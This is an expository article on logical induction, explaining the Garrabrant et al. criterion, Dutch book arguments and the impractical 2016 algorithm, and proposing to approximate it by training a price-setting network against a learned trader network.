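# Approximating the logical induction criterion by training predictors against learned traders

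## What does the logical induction criterion ask of a predictor?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to logical claims, such as claims about numbers or the output of a program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) developed the theory. Its central requirement, the logical induction criterion, is that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's probabilities. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow to run. A neural network trained to set the probabilities while a second network learns to bet against it might be a substitute. Whether that could work depends on exactly what the criterion requires.

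### Uncertainty about facts that are already fixed

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), an introduction for mathematicians, opens with the question of what the 10^100th digit of pi is. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The definition of pi determines the answer, so people are unsure of it only because nobody has the computing power to work it out. Mathematicians routinely make estimates of this kind. For instance, before any divisibility tests, they can reasonably give a very large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime.

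Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a coin toss nobody has seen. Someone may be unable to predict what a computer will print because they don't know the input, which they would have to observe. If they know both the program and the input but haven't had time to work through the steps, more thinking is enough.

Ordinary probability theory deals only with uncertainty that comes from missing observations. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1+1=2" logically implies that the digit is a 7, so anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as they are that 1+1=2. Giving the 7 a probability of 1/10, or even 0.999, breaks the law. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem in 1967, starting from an example by the statistician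 Leonard Savage. In it, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

### The Dutch book argument

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that the best arguments for the laws of probability are also arguments against dropping the offending law. The oldest of them, from Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.7 should regard 70 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a share that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose that person gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A bookmaker sells them one share of each for a total of 1.20 dollars. Exactly one share pays out, so the bookmaker gains 20 cents whether or not it rains.

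A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit however the claims turn out. Two theorems in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* together show that prices allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the laws of probability, provided one is careful about which bets and which losses count.

Ramsey mentioned the "cunning better" only in passing. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, interprets the certain loss as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency, in which the person puts two different prices on the same thing depending on how someone describes it. That inconsistency matters even if nobody loses real money, so the interpretation extends easily to a predictor, meaning here any program that outputs probabilities, even though it has no money to lose.

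But the Dutch book argument sets too high a standard when applied to logic. A share in a true statement of arithmetic always pays 1, so a bookmaker who knows the proof can make a certain profit at any lower price. The standard can even favour guessing. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who must post odds on a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Posting 0.5 guarantees that a Dutch book exists, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 avoids one if it happens to be right, even though 0.5 may better reflect what the person knows.

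Hacking's remedy was to change what counts as a certain loss. On his account, a loss is certain if it occurs in every world that the person has not yet ruled out, even if logic rules some of those worlds out. Pettigrew gives an example with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". For someone who has not noticed this, all eight combinations of true and false are open, and no prices allow a Dutch book. Once the person notices, four combinations remain, and the price of C must be at least that of A and that of B, and at most their sum. If the person then learns that A and B exclude each other, the price of C must equal the sum.

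This allows for ignorance, but it accepts any prices until the person has worked out the connection. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals give no way to set probabilities while a relationship is suspected but unproved, which is when most mathematical judgement happens. Their criterion also uses a set of worlds that shrinks as proofs arrive, but it adds a bettor who trades day after day and can hold a share until the proof comes in. A predictor that misses a pattern then loses to a bettor who spotted it early.

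### The parts of the criterion

The probability that the predictor gives a claim is also the price of a share that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if not. The predictor posts new prices every day, forever, and must buy or sell shares at those prices.

A slow deductive process, such as a theorem prover, runs alongside the predictor. It outputs more proved sentences each day and never retracts one. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

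An admissible world assigns true or false to every claim in a way that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes true everything that the deductive process has revealed so far. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "propositionally consistent". A world in which the same digit of pi is both a 3 and a 7 stays admissible until the deductive process reveals something that excludes it. The test deliberately leaves out deeper contradictions like this one, because checking for them would take the unlimited reasoning that the theory is meant to avoid.

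A trader is a strategy for choosing how many shares of each claim to buy or sell each day, given the prices up to and including that day's. In one of the paper's examples, the trader compares the price of a claim with the price of its double negation. If the two differ by d, the trader buys d shares of the cheaper one and sells d shares of the more expensive one. Both shares pay the same in every admissible world, so the trader gains d² each time.

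Orders must vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes a trader jump from buying to selling. This requirement is needed because of self-referential claims such as "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". That claim is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy, and false at 50 cents or more, so a trader should sell. If the trader could switch abruptly, it would buy or sell at every price. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which the trader does nothing.

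A trader is efficiently computable if a program can produce its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues allow other limits. For example, a limit on the order of n² steps would give a less demanding criterion and faster predictors. The choice of limit determines the trader class, which is the set of traders a predictor has to be safe against.

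Exploitation can now have an exact definition. Write P_i(φ) for the price of claim φ on day i, and s_i(φ) for the number of shares of it that the trader buys that day, with negative numbers for sales. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's net worth after day n, judged in world W, is

worth(n, W) = Σ (over days i ≤ n and claims φ) s_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ)).

The trader exploits the prices if this number, taken over every day n and every world still admissible on that day, is bounded below and unbounded above. In other words, the trader's possible losses stay within some fixed limit, while its possible gains have no limit.

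The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the predictor's sequence of prices, relative to the given deductive process. Any sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

### A three-day ledger

Let A be the claim that some distant digit of pi is less than 7, and B the claim that the same digit is greater than 3. Every digit satisfies at least one of these claims, and 4, 5 and 6 satisfy both. The logical form of the claims doesn't show that at least one must be true, so at first all four combinations of true and false are admissible. A predictor that gave the ten digits equal probability would post 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. Suppose the predictor in this example instead posts 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, and the deductive process reveals "A or B" on day 3. The last four columns give the trader's worth, in dollars, in each kind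 of world.

| Day | Proved so far | Order | Both true | Only A true | Only B true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing about A or B | buy 10 shares of A for 4 | +6 | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | nothing about A or B | buy 10 shares of B for 3 | +13 | +3 | +3 | −7 |
| 3 | "A or B" | none | +13 | +3 | +3 | no longer admissible |

On day 3 the trader does nothing, but its position improves because the one kind of world in which it loses is no longer admissible. It now has a guaranteed profit of 3, the amount its bets earn in the worst admissible world. Nobody has computed the digit or proved either claim. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar case in which neither claim ever has a proof, and the gain still counts.

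The predictor failed de Finetti's standard on day 1, since "A or B" was true all along, but by day 3 it has still not failed the logical induction criterion. The trader's possible worths so far run from −7 to +13. If the predictor corrects its prices on day 4 and the trader never bets again, those worths will never exceed 13, and exploitation requires them to have no upper bound. But suppose the prices stay at 0.40 and 0.30 forever, and from day 4 the trader buys ten shares of each claim daily. Each round costs 7 and returns at least 10 in any admissible world. By day n the trader is worth at least 3 × (n − 2), which grows without limit, and it was never worth less than −7, so it exploits the prices.

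A trader whose possible gains grow without limit is still only gambling if its possible losses do too. For example, a trader might buy one share a day, at a constant price of 0.40, of a claim that the deductive process never proves or refutes. After n days, the trader is worth 0.6n in worlds where the claim is true and −0.4n in worlds where it is false.

A trader can also exploit prices without ever having a guaranteed profit. Suppose the price of the same undecided claim falls towards zero. Roughly, the trader buys one share when the price is below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1 dollar in total, but its worth keeps rising in the worlds where the claim is true. A logical inductor must therefore keep the price of an undecidable claim away from zero and, by a symmetric argument, away from 1.

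A predictor can meet the criterion despite any finite stretch of bad prices. The criterion has to allow this because, on any given day, a predictor with limited time will have made mistakes that somebody can find. As a result, no finite record of trading can by itself establish whether a predictor meets the criterion.

### What follows from the criterion

The criterion is lenient about any particular day but has strong consequences in the long run, because traders can profit from any pattern that an efficient program can detect until the prices reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every claim converges, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever, and that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey all the laws of probability. The prices are also calibrated in a certain sense: among decidable claims in an efficiently generated list that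 the predictor prices near 0.8, the proportion that are true tends to about 0.8, if it tends to anything. If no efficient method predicts the remote digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. The predictor also learns patterns before proofs arrive. If a fast program writes out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof is still very far off. The 2016 paper also proves a theorem on trust in one's later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, restates it: roughly, conditional on its later price for a claim being above 0.7, a logical inductor already gives the claim at least about 0.7. All of these results describe the limit, with poor bounds at best on how long a user would have to wait.

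### From the criterion to a training game

For every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Practical predictors today are mostly neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable weights. A neural network turns an input, such as the text of a claim, into an output, such as a price.

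Gradient training is the usual way to set a network's weights. A computer measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many thousands of times or more.

In a min-max game, one player tries to lower a score and the other tries to raise it. A predictor network and a trader network can play such a game during training, with the trader's profit as the score. Gradient steps change the trader's weights to raise the profit and the predictor's weights to lower it.

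Under both the criterion and a training game, prices are good if even the best trader gains little against them. But the two differ greatly, because the criterion covers every polynomial-time trader over an infinite run, whereas a training game has one trader, of one size, that gradient steps happened to find in a finite time. How close can a predictor come to satisfying the criterion by training against such a trader?

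## How does the known algorithm find unexploitable prices, and why can it not be run?

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm sets new prices every day in two stages. First, a procedure named TradingFirm merges a growing list of traders into one combined trader. Then another procedure, MarketMaker, searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever claims are true. TradingFirm builds the combined trader so that it exploits the prices if any trader on the list does, so if the combined trader can't exploit them, no trader on the list can.

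### Listing and budgeting the traders

The criterion covers every trader whose program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm needs a list of all these traders. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, using the polynomial as a time limit, because no general method can tell whether a program will always finish within a polynomial number of steps. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial gives for n. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the trader uses it. Otherwise the trader does nothing that day. Every entry is therefore an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

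Trader k starts on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. The late start doesn't affect the proof, because missing a finite number of days changes a trader's worth by a finite amount.

Adding up the traders' orders could hide a skilled trader's profit. A reckless trader could lose money faster than the skilled one made it, and the total would show no profit even while the skilled trader was exploiting the prices. A procedure named Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to an allowance of b dollars. Suppose a trader has an allowance of $5, its holdings are worth −$3 in some admissible world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. The trader can lose only $2 more, so Budgeter halves the whole order, and the trader never trades again.

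By definition, a trader that exploits the prices has limited possible losses, so if its loss limit is set at a large enough whole number of dollars, b, Budgeter does not change its orders. Nobody can know in advance how large b must be, so the algorithm includes copies of every trader with limits of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on.

This is also the only step in which proofs affect prices. MarketMaker tests prices against all combinations of true and false, but Budgeter considers only the admissible worlds. Once the deductive process has revealed that a claim is true, buying it for 90 cents cannot lose money in any admissible world, so Budgeter never restricts a trader for buying it. Selling it for 90 cents loses 10 cents in all of them, so a trader that keeps selling will use up its allowance. The remaining orders push the price towards $1. The algorithm needs no information about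 what the claims mean. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its input as just a series of statements such as "claim 92305 or claim 19666 is true" and "claim 8517 is false".

### The combined trader

TradingFirm adds up the orders of all these copies, after multiplying those of trader k with allowance b by 2^(−k−b). The first trader's 1-dollar copy has a weight of 1/4, its 2-dollar copy 1/8, the second trader's 1-dollar copy also 1/8, and so on. The most that the combined trader can lose in any admissible world is then

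Σ (over all k and b) b × 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars.

Suppose that one copy exploits the prices. Its possible gains have no limit, even after they are multiplied by a small fixed positive weight. All the other copies together can subtract at most 2 dollars, so the combined trader's possible gains also have no limit, and it exploits the prices.

A computer can work out the sum even though it has infinitely many terms. On day n only the first n traders are active, and each can have staked only up to a computable limit so far. All copies of a trader with allowances above that limit place identical orders, so the procedure can treat them as one.

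### Searching for prices

A trader's strategy for the day is a formula that gives the number of shares it trades as a function of the prices. MarketMaker can therefore compute the combined trader's order at any prices before posting them. On day n, it looks for prices at which that order would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. This limit is 50 cents on day 1 and halves each day.

For example, suppose two traders can trade shares in a single claim at price p. The first wants to buy 3(0.8 − p) shares and the second wants to buy 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. Their combined order is 2.8 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.7. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so whatever one gains the other loses. The table shows what happens at this and other prices.

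| Price | First trader | Second trader | Combined order | Gain if true | Gain if false | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.40 | −0.40 | on day 1 only |
| 0.60 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.16 | −0.24 | on days 1 and 2 |
| 0.70 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every day |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.08 | +0.32 | on day 1 only |

The price of 0.7 is an average of 0.8 and 0.4, in which the first trader counts three times as much as the second because it places larger orders. The first trader's influence depends on its record. If bad bets on other claims bring its possible loss to 1 dollar, its 1-dollar copy, which carries half of its total weight, stops trading. Its demand then falls to 1.5(0.8 − p), and the price that balances the orders falls to 0.64. After a second dollar of losses, the price is about 0.57. Each further dollar halves the first trader's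 influence again and moves the price towards the second trader's 0.4.

In any world, the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars over all the days, a total of no more than 1 dollar. Its gains have a limit, so it doesn't exploit the prices. If any trader on the list exploited them, the combined trader would too. The list contains every efficient trader, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

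The argument also gives a very loose limit on each trader's gains. If the combined trader never gains more than 1 dollar, and all the other copies together never lose more than 2, then trader k with allowance b can be worth at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 10 with an allowance of 5, that is 98,304 dollars. For trader 100 with an allowance of 1, it is about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. Actual gains may be far smaller, but the proof gives no tighter limit.

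### Why demand has to be continuous

MarketMaker's search succeeds only if suitable prices exist. They might not exist if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling as a price rose. One example involves the claim "I am true if and only if my price is below one half". A trader that buys one share when the price is below 0.50 and sells one otherwise gains at least 50 cents at every price, so from day 2 the search would run forever.

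Suppose instead that the trader buys one share at 0.49 or less, sells one at 0.51 or more, and changes its order steadily in between. It does nothing at exactly 0.50, so MarketMaker can post that price. The claim is false at that price, so anyone who knew the exact price could estimate the claim's probability more accurately than 0.50. But a trader whose orders vary continuously can't act on an arbitrarily small difference in price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing prices with finite precision.

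A further theorem covers a series of such claims, one for each day, where each is true exactly when its price that day is below 0.8. The prices approach 0.8, coming so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of 0.8 they will fall on. The proportion of true claims returns again and again to about 0.8.

Many claims are harder to price than one because the order for A may depend on the price of B and vice versa, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers this case, states that any continuous function from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. A list of prices for m claims is a point in an m-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1.

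The proof applies the theorem to a function that adjusts prices. The function raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. At the fixed point, no price changes, so for each claim the trader either doesn't trade it, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0. Since a share pays between 0 and 1 dollars, the combined trader gains nothing in any world.

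The theorem proves that such prices exist but does not show how to find them. Applying the adjustment repeatedly may not find them either. In the two-trader example, the adjusted price is p + 2.8 − 4p, or 2.8 − 3p, cut off at 0 and 1. Starting from 0.60, the price goes to 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Smaller steps would fix this case, but with several claims even tiny steps can circle the right prices without reaching them.

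MarketMaker therefore uses brute force. It goes through every list of fractions between 0 and 1, calculates the combined trader's order at each, and takes the first list that passes the test. The search always ends because continuity guarantees that prices close enough to the fixed point also pass, and some list of fractions is that close.

### The cost of running it

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. For ten claims priced in whole cents, there are 101^10, or about 10^20, lists of prices. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 3,500 years to test them all for a single day. The limit on the combined trader's gain also halves every day. By day 10, the only acceptable prices in the two-trader example are from about 0.6992 to 0.7003. As this range keeps halving,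 the search needs a finer grid, and a grid twice as fine has about a thousand times as many price lists for ten claims.

Budgeter adds more computation because it has to find the worst admissible world for each trader, and 30 claims can have about a billion combinations of true and false. It runs before the day's prices are known, so it outputs a formula with a part for every admissible world. MarketMaker then has to evaluate that formula at every list of prices it tries.

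The list of traders may be the worst of the three. If it runs from shorter programs to longer ones, a typical 100-bit program, equivalent to about twelve characters of text, comes after roughly 2^100 others and so starts trading on about day 2^100. At a billion days of trading per second, reaching that day would take thousands of times the age of the universe. Even then, the program's weight would be so small that the proof's limit on its gains would be extremely large. Any useful trading strategy is probably much longer than twelve characters.

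A faster algorithm wouldn't remove every difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computer programs, no computable function gives a deadline by which each provable claim's price will be near 1 and stay there. With such a function, a program could decide whether any claim is provable, which is impossible. The program would run two searches side by side, one for a proof of the claim and one for a day after the deadline on which the price is still too low. If the claim is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because a logical inductor keeps the price of an unprovable claim some distance below 1.

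The theorem would also apply to a neural network that met the criterion. It rules out a single deadline rule for all provable claims, but leaves open whether useful deadlines exist for narrower families of claims. Researchers can still measure how fast prices improve in practice.

### Would a shorter list of traders do?

The algorithm cannot drop traders with negligible weights and still guarantee that its prices meet the criterion. A trader with unlimited gains still has unlimited gains after multiplication by 2^(−1000), so ignoring even one trader may leave the prices open to exploitation. This suggests that logical inductors are hard to approximate in a way that many other mathematical ideals are not. A computer can replace a smooth curve with a finite number of points and keep the error within a known limit, but there is no comparable shortcut for trying every possible strategy.

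Requiring complete coverage also has odd results. The binary digits of pi look random, and a reasoner with little time would sensibly give a distant one a probability of 0.5. But a program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so some efficient trader does so and bets on the answer. For large n, a logical inductor's price for "the nth binary digit of pi is a 1" must therefore be close to the right answer by day n. Prices can reflect ignorance only for digits too remote for any efficient trader to compute.

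One possible remedy is to require safety only against simple traders, meaning those whose orders a short program can produce. There are finitely many programs of up to 100 bits, or any other fixed length, so the list of traders would be finite. The prices would reflect patterns that a short program can detect, but could miss others. The algorithm would still be impractical, because the list could be enormous and a short program can run for a very long time. A usable class of traders would also need a limit on running time.

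Garrabrant and colleagues allow such changes to the trader class, although prices that are safe only against linear-time traders, for example, would lack some of the properties they prove. They cite Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction as a precedent. It combines all computable hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, but practical methods that combine several predictors work on a similar principle and often predict well. For logical induction, they propose choosing a narrow subject and a collection of fast traders, and using gradient descent, the standard form of gradient training, to find approximately stable prices. They wrote in 2016 that nobody had tested whether this would learn logical patterns well.

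### A market behind every logical inductor

A predictor can meet the criterion without simulating traders, but its prices always match the prices that some market containing every efficient trader would produce.

To see why, suppose one trader can't exploit a sequence of prices, and a second trader always takes the other side. When the first buys 5 shares, the second sells 5. Their orders cancel, so the prices balance this two-trader market. This would work at any prices if the second trader could lose unlimited money, but its allowance is finite, and it loses exactly what the first trader gains. If the first trader exploited the prices, the second would eventually exhaust any finite allowance, and the orders would no longer cancel. Because the first trader can't exploit them, the second trader's possible losses are limited, and a large enough finite allowance covers them. The same argument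 works if the first trader is the weighted sum of all efficient traders, because their total allowance is finite.

So using a market as the model excludes no solutions. If a neural network met the criterion, its prices would match those of some such market, even if nothing inside the network resembled a trader. But the result does not help find the prices, because the second trader's orders come from prices that are already known.

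### Four jobs for a trained system

A trained system that replaces this algorithm needs another way to do four jobs. It has to list traders, or produce a strong one without a list, and it has to find prices without trying every combination. Gradient training is a candidate for both jobs. The system also has to budget traders so that they can't make a large profit just by taking a large risk, which a cap on stakes could do. Finally, it has to obtain proofs, and a theorem prover is a candidate for that. The algorithm takes proofs as given, even though a process that reveals every theorem with a proof of up to n characters may have to check exponentially many strings.

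## How would the criterion become a training game between two networks?

A training game replaces the list of traders with a network that learns to trade, and the search for prices with a network that learns to set them. In each round, the predictor, a network with weights θ, gives a price to every claim in a small batch of claims. The trader, a network with weights τ, takes the claims and prices and returns a portfolio, the number of shares to buy or sell for each claim. Gradient steps then change τ to raise the trader's profit and θ to lower it.

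### One round of the game

Number the claims in a batch from 1 to m. Let p_j be the price of claim j and x_j the number of shares of it that the trader buys, with negative numbers for sales. Let w_j be 1 if claim j is true in world w and 0 if it is false. One way to score the portfolio is by its guaranteed profit:

profit(x, p) = min (over admissible worlds w) Σ_j x_j × (w_j − p_j).

This is the criterion's net worth formula for a single day, in the world that is worst for the trader. The whole game is then

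min (over θ) max (over τ) of the average of profit(x, p) over batches, with Σ_j |x_j| ≤ 1.

The prices p depend on θ, and the portfolio x depends on τ, the claims and the prices.

Consider again the claims that a distant digit of pi is less than 7 (A) and that it is greater than 3 (B). Suppose a proof of "A or B" is already available and the predictor posts prices of 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B. The best portfolio within the limit is half a share of each. It costs 0.35 and returns at least 0.50, which guarantees a profit of at least 0.15.

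For a fixed portfolio, raising the price of claim j by a small amount lowers the profit by x_j times that amount. A gradient step on the prices therefore raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, in proportion to the size of the order. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same adjustment, with a full-sized step, in their proof that stable prices exist. In the example, a step of size 0.1 moves the prices to 0.45 and 0.35 and cuts the profit to 0.10. After two more steps the prices are 0.55 and 0.45, and no portfolio has a guaranteed profit. In a real game the steps change θ rather than the prices directly, so they also move the prices of other claims that the network treats similarly. This might let a trained predictor price claims that did not appear in training.

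The example also shows a weakness. Equal probabilities for the ten digits would give prices of 0.70 and 0.60, but the game stopped at the first prices that left no Dutch book. A predictor could likewise give 0.5 to every claim and its negation, and a trader that only compares the two would never profit. So the predictor needs some other reason to be right. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trains a language model on the sum of three terms:

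loss = task loss + λ × trader's profit + anchor.

The task loss is the model's error on its ordinary work, such as answering questions. The number λ sets how heavily the trader's profit counts. The anchor applies a scoring rule to claims whose truth is known.

### What the rules of the game prevent

Profit grows in proportion to the size of a portfolio. Without a limit, a trader that found the guaranteed 15-cent profit above could buy a million times as many shares and earn $150,000. Gradient steps would keep enlarging its orders and do little to help it find a second error. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, and Dragonevskiy both cap the total number of shares bought and sold at 1. Under this cap, the best guaranteed profit equals the smallest d such that moving each price by at most d can remove every Dutch book, a result Dragonevskiy restates from earlier work. In the example,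 d is 0.15.

A cost that rises with the square of the order size could replace the cap. Under a cap, the best trader puts its whole stake on the most profitable portfolio, so its orders can flip when prices barely change. For example, it sells half a share each of a claim and its negation if their prices add up to 1.001, but buys the same amounts if they add up to 0.999. With a squared cost, the orders shrink smoothly to zero as the pricing error does.

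A neural network's orders normally vary continuously with prices, as the 2016 theory requires, although they can change very steeply. Garrabrant and colleagues build trading strategies from prices and fixed numbers using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by a number of at least 1. Many simple networks use only the first three operations, and scaling down a portfolio that exceeds the cap needs only the fourth. Once its weights are fixed, such a network is a valid trading strategy under the 2016 definition. If an efficient program also supplies the claims, the network is one of the traders the criterion covers.

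The trader has to place its orders after the predictor sets prices. If the predictor could see the orders first, it could charge 1 for every share the trader buys and pay 0 for every share it sells, so the trader would never profit. A trader that ordered without seeing prices could only profit from errors that are usually in the same direction. Suppose the prices of a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 in half of the batches and 0.8 in the other half. A trader that sees the prices can earn 0.1 every time by selling half a share of each when the total is 1.2 and buying half a share of each when it is 0.8. A trader that always sells half a share of each gains 0.1 in half of the batches and loses 0.1 in the rest.

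Because a trader sees the prices, it also doesn't need an opinion about the claims. In most methods that combine experts, each expert makes its own predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader can contribute one small correction, such as noticing that two prices add up to too little, even if it has nothing to contribute about the claims' subject matter.

Prices affect the trader's profit both by setting the cost of each share and by changing what the trader orders. A designer has to decide whether the predictor's gradient should include the second effect. The choice usually makes no difference if the trader is already optimal, because a small change to an optimal order barely changes the profit, but it can matter a lot with a half-trained trader. Suppose a trader compares a claim with its negation only when both prices are below 0.8, and its orders shrink steeply as the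 prices approach that limit. If both prices are 0.79, a gradient that includes the trader's response may push them above 0.8, where the trader stops trading even though the prices are less consistent than before. A gradient that leaves out the response lowers both prices, because the trader is selling.

MarketMaker accounts for the trader's full response to prices, which is safe because its combined trader includes every trader on the list. A single network, however, may do nothing at some prices only because it has a blind spot there. Leaving the response out therefore looks like the better default, though the predictor may overshoot because it doesn't account for how the orders will change.

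Under the criterion, a trader can bet on any claim on any day, but the training game needs some way to choose the claims in each batch. If the predictor chose them, it could keep to claims like 1+1=2, for which its prices are already right. If the trader chose them, it could look for the predictor's worst errors, but it could also construct claims whose answers only it has. For example, it could multiply two large random primes and offer the claim that the product's smaller prime factor ends in a 3. The trader would already have the answer, while the predictor would have to factor the product, which takes far more computation. The trader would profit without exposing any mistake that the predictor could correct. The criterion doesn't have this problem, because its traders are fixed programs with no private randomness, so another efficient trader can repeat their steps.

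A separate generator avoids both difficulties. Dragonevskiy's generator fills in templates with invented or real names and facts, so the logical links within a batch are known in advance. But the trader can then find only the kinds of error that somebody thought to write into the templates. The generator also has to put linked claims in the same batch, or the trader can't compare their prices.

A generator could concentrate on claims that matter to a user, which the 2016 algorithm cannot do. The forum post *Variations of the Garrabrant inductor* suggests a similar change to the algorithm itself. The modified algorithm would run the traders on one chosen claim first, and then on other claims, each with a probability proportional to its influence on the chosen claim's price. The post's author expects that it would be hard to prove that this is faster, and doesn't know whether it would work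 in practice.

A game can have one trader or many. A single trader must store all its strategies in one set of weights, and under a cap it does best by betting only on the largest error it has found. Smaller errors remain until the predictor has corrected that one. The trader may also lose an old strategy while learning a new one, and the old error could then return. Keeping several traders, including frozen copies from earlier in training, makes this less likely. Each trader then needs its own cap, and the predictor's penalty should count only the traders that make a profit. Otherwise some traders' losses could offset others' gains, which is the problem Budgeter solves. More traders require more computation, and several may learn the same strategy.

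Finally, the traders' wealth can carry over from one batch to the next, as it does under Budgeter, or reset with each batch. If it resets, a bad trader keeps its full influence on prices until gradient steps improve it. Carrying wealth over would make a trader's influence depend on its record and let traders hold shares for longer than one batch.

Holding shares safely requires memory, as an example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows. A trader buys a share whenever the price is low and sells whenever it is high, but doesn't track how many shares it owns. It might buy 10 shares over several days and sell them, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000. Every cycle makes a profit, but the amount at risk grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the prices. Their proof uses a trader that records its holdings and never owns more than one share. A trader network could receive its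 current holdings as an extra input, but it would be harder to train because the profit from an order might arrive thousands of steps later, after the predictor has changed.

### Three ways for a trader to profit

A trader can bet that a claim will turn out to be true or false, that the prices of related claims are inconsistent, or that a price will move.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate bets on claims that are settled later with a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. No general proof of this exists, but running the program on input n proves the claim "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2". A trader can buy one share of such a claim whenever the price is below 95 cents, wait for the run to finish, collect 1 dollar and start again. It never risks more than 95 cents, and it gains at least 5 cents each time. This kind of trade requires spotting a pattern in what is true, and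 often waiting a long time.

Bets across linked claims need neither. For example, the half shares of A and B above guarantee a profit of 0.15 even if no one ever computes the digit.

A trader betting on price movements might buy a share at 0.40 and sell it at 0.60, gaining 20 cents in every world even if the claim is never settled. Trades like this are why a logical inductor's prices converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a related theorem that the price of a claim comes to match the logical inductor's own expectation of its later price. An inductor that expects to be more confident in a claim next week should therefore already be more confident in it today.

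The criterion covers all three kinds of bet, because a trader's net worth includes all its trades from every day so far. A game with separate batches fully preserves only bets across linked claims. It allows bets on individual claims if their truth values are available when the batch ends, but a trader can't keep a share beyond that point to wait for a proof. It rules out bets on price movements, because each claim has only one price before the account closes.

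One way to bring back bets on price movements would be to let the trader buy at prices from a saved, earlier version of the predictor and sell at current prices. But training can't change the saved version, so the predictor could reduce the trader's profit only by keeping its current prices close to the old ones, which would discourage learning.

A better design might have one predictor price each claim twice, first quickly and then after more computation or after seeing more proofs. If the second price is predictably higher, the trader buys at the first and sells at the second, and training can raise the first. The second price would need an anchor, because otherwise the predictor could avoid the penalty by ignoring the extra information. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that pursues a similar goal without a trader. The study found that language models' predictions violate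 the martingale property, which requires the expected next prediction to equal the current one. Further training on a consistency loss reduced the violations.

### What replaces each part of the algorithm

The table compares the parts of the 2016 algorithm with their substitutes in a game with one trader, separate batches and a cap on stakes.

| Job | 2016 algorithm | Training game | What the game gives up |
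|---|---|---|---|
| Supply traders | lists every program with every time limit | gradient steps on a trader network | strategies that the network can't represent or training doesn't find |
| Combine traders | TradingFirm adds them up with fixed weights | one network stores many strategies | certainty that an old strategy stays in the mix |
| Limit losses | Budgeter tracks each trader's account | a cap on each portfolio | any effect of a trader's past record |
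| Find prices | MarketMaker tries every list of fractions | gradient steps on a predictor network | a proven limit on the trader's gain each day |
| Obtain proofs | a deductive process reveals theorems | a generator of claims with known links, or a theorem prover | with a generator, all links outside its templates |

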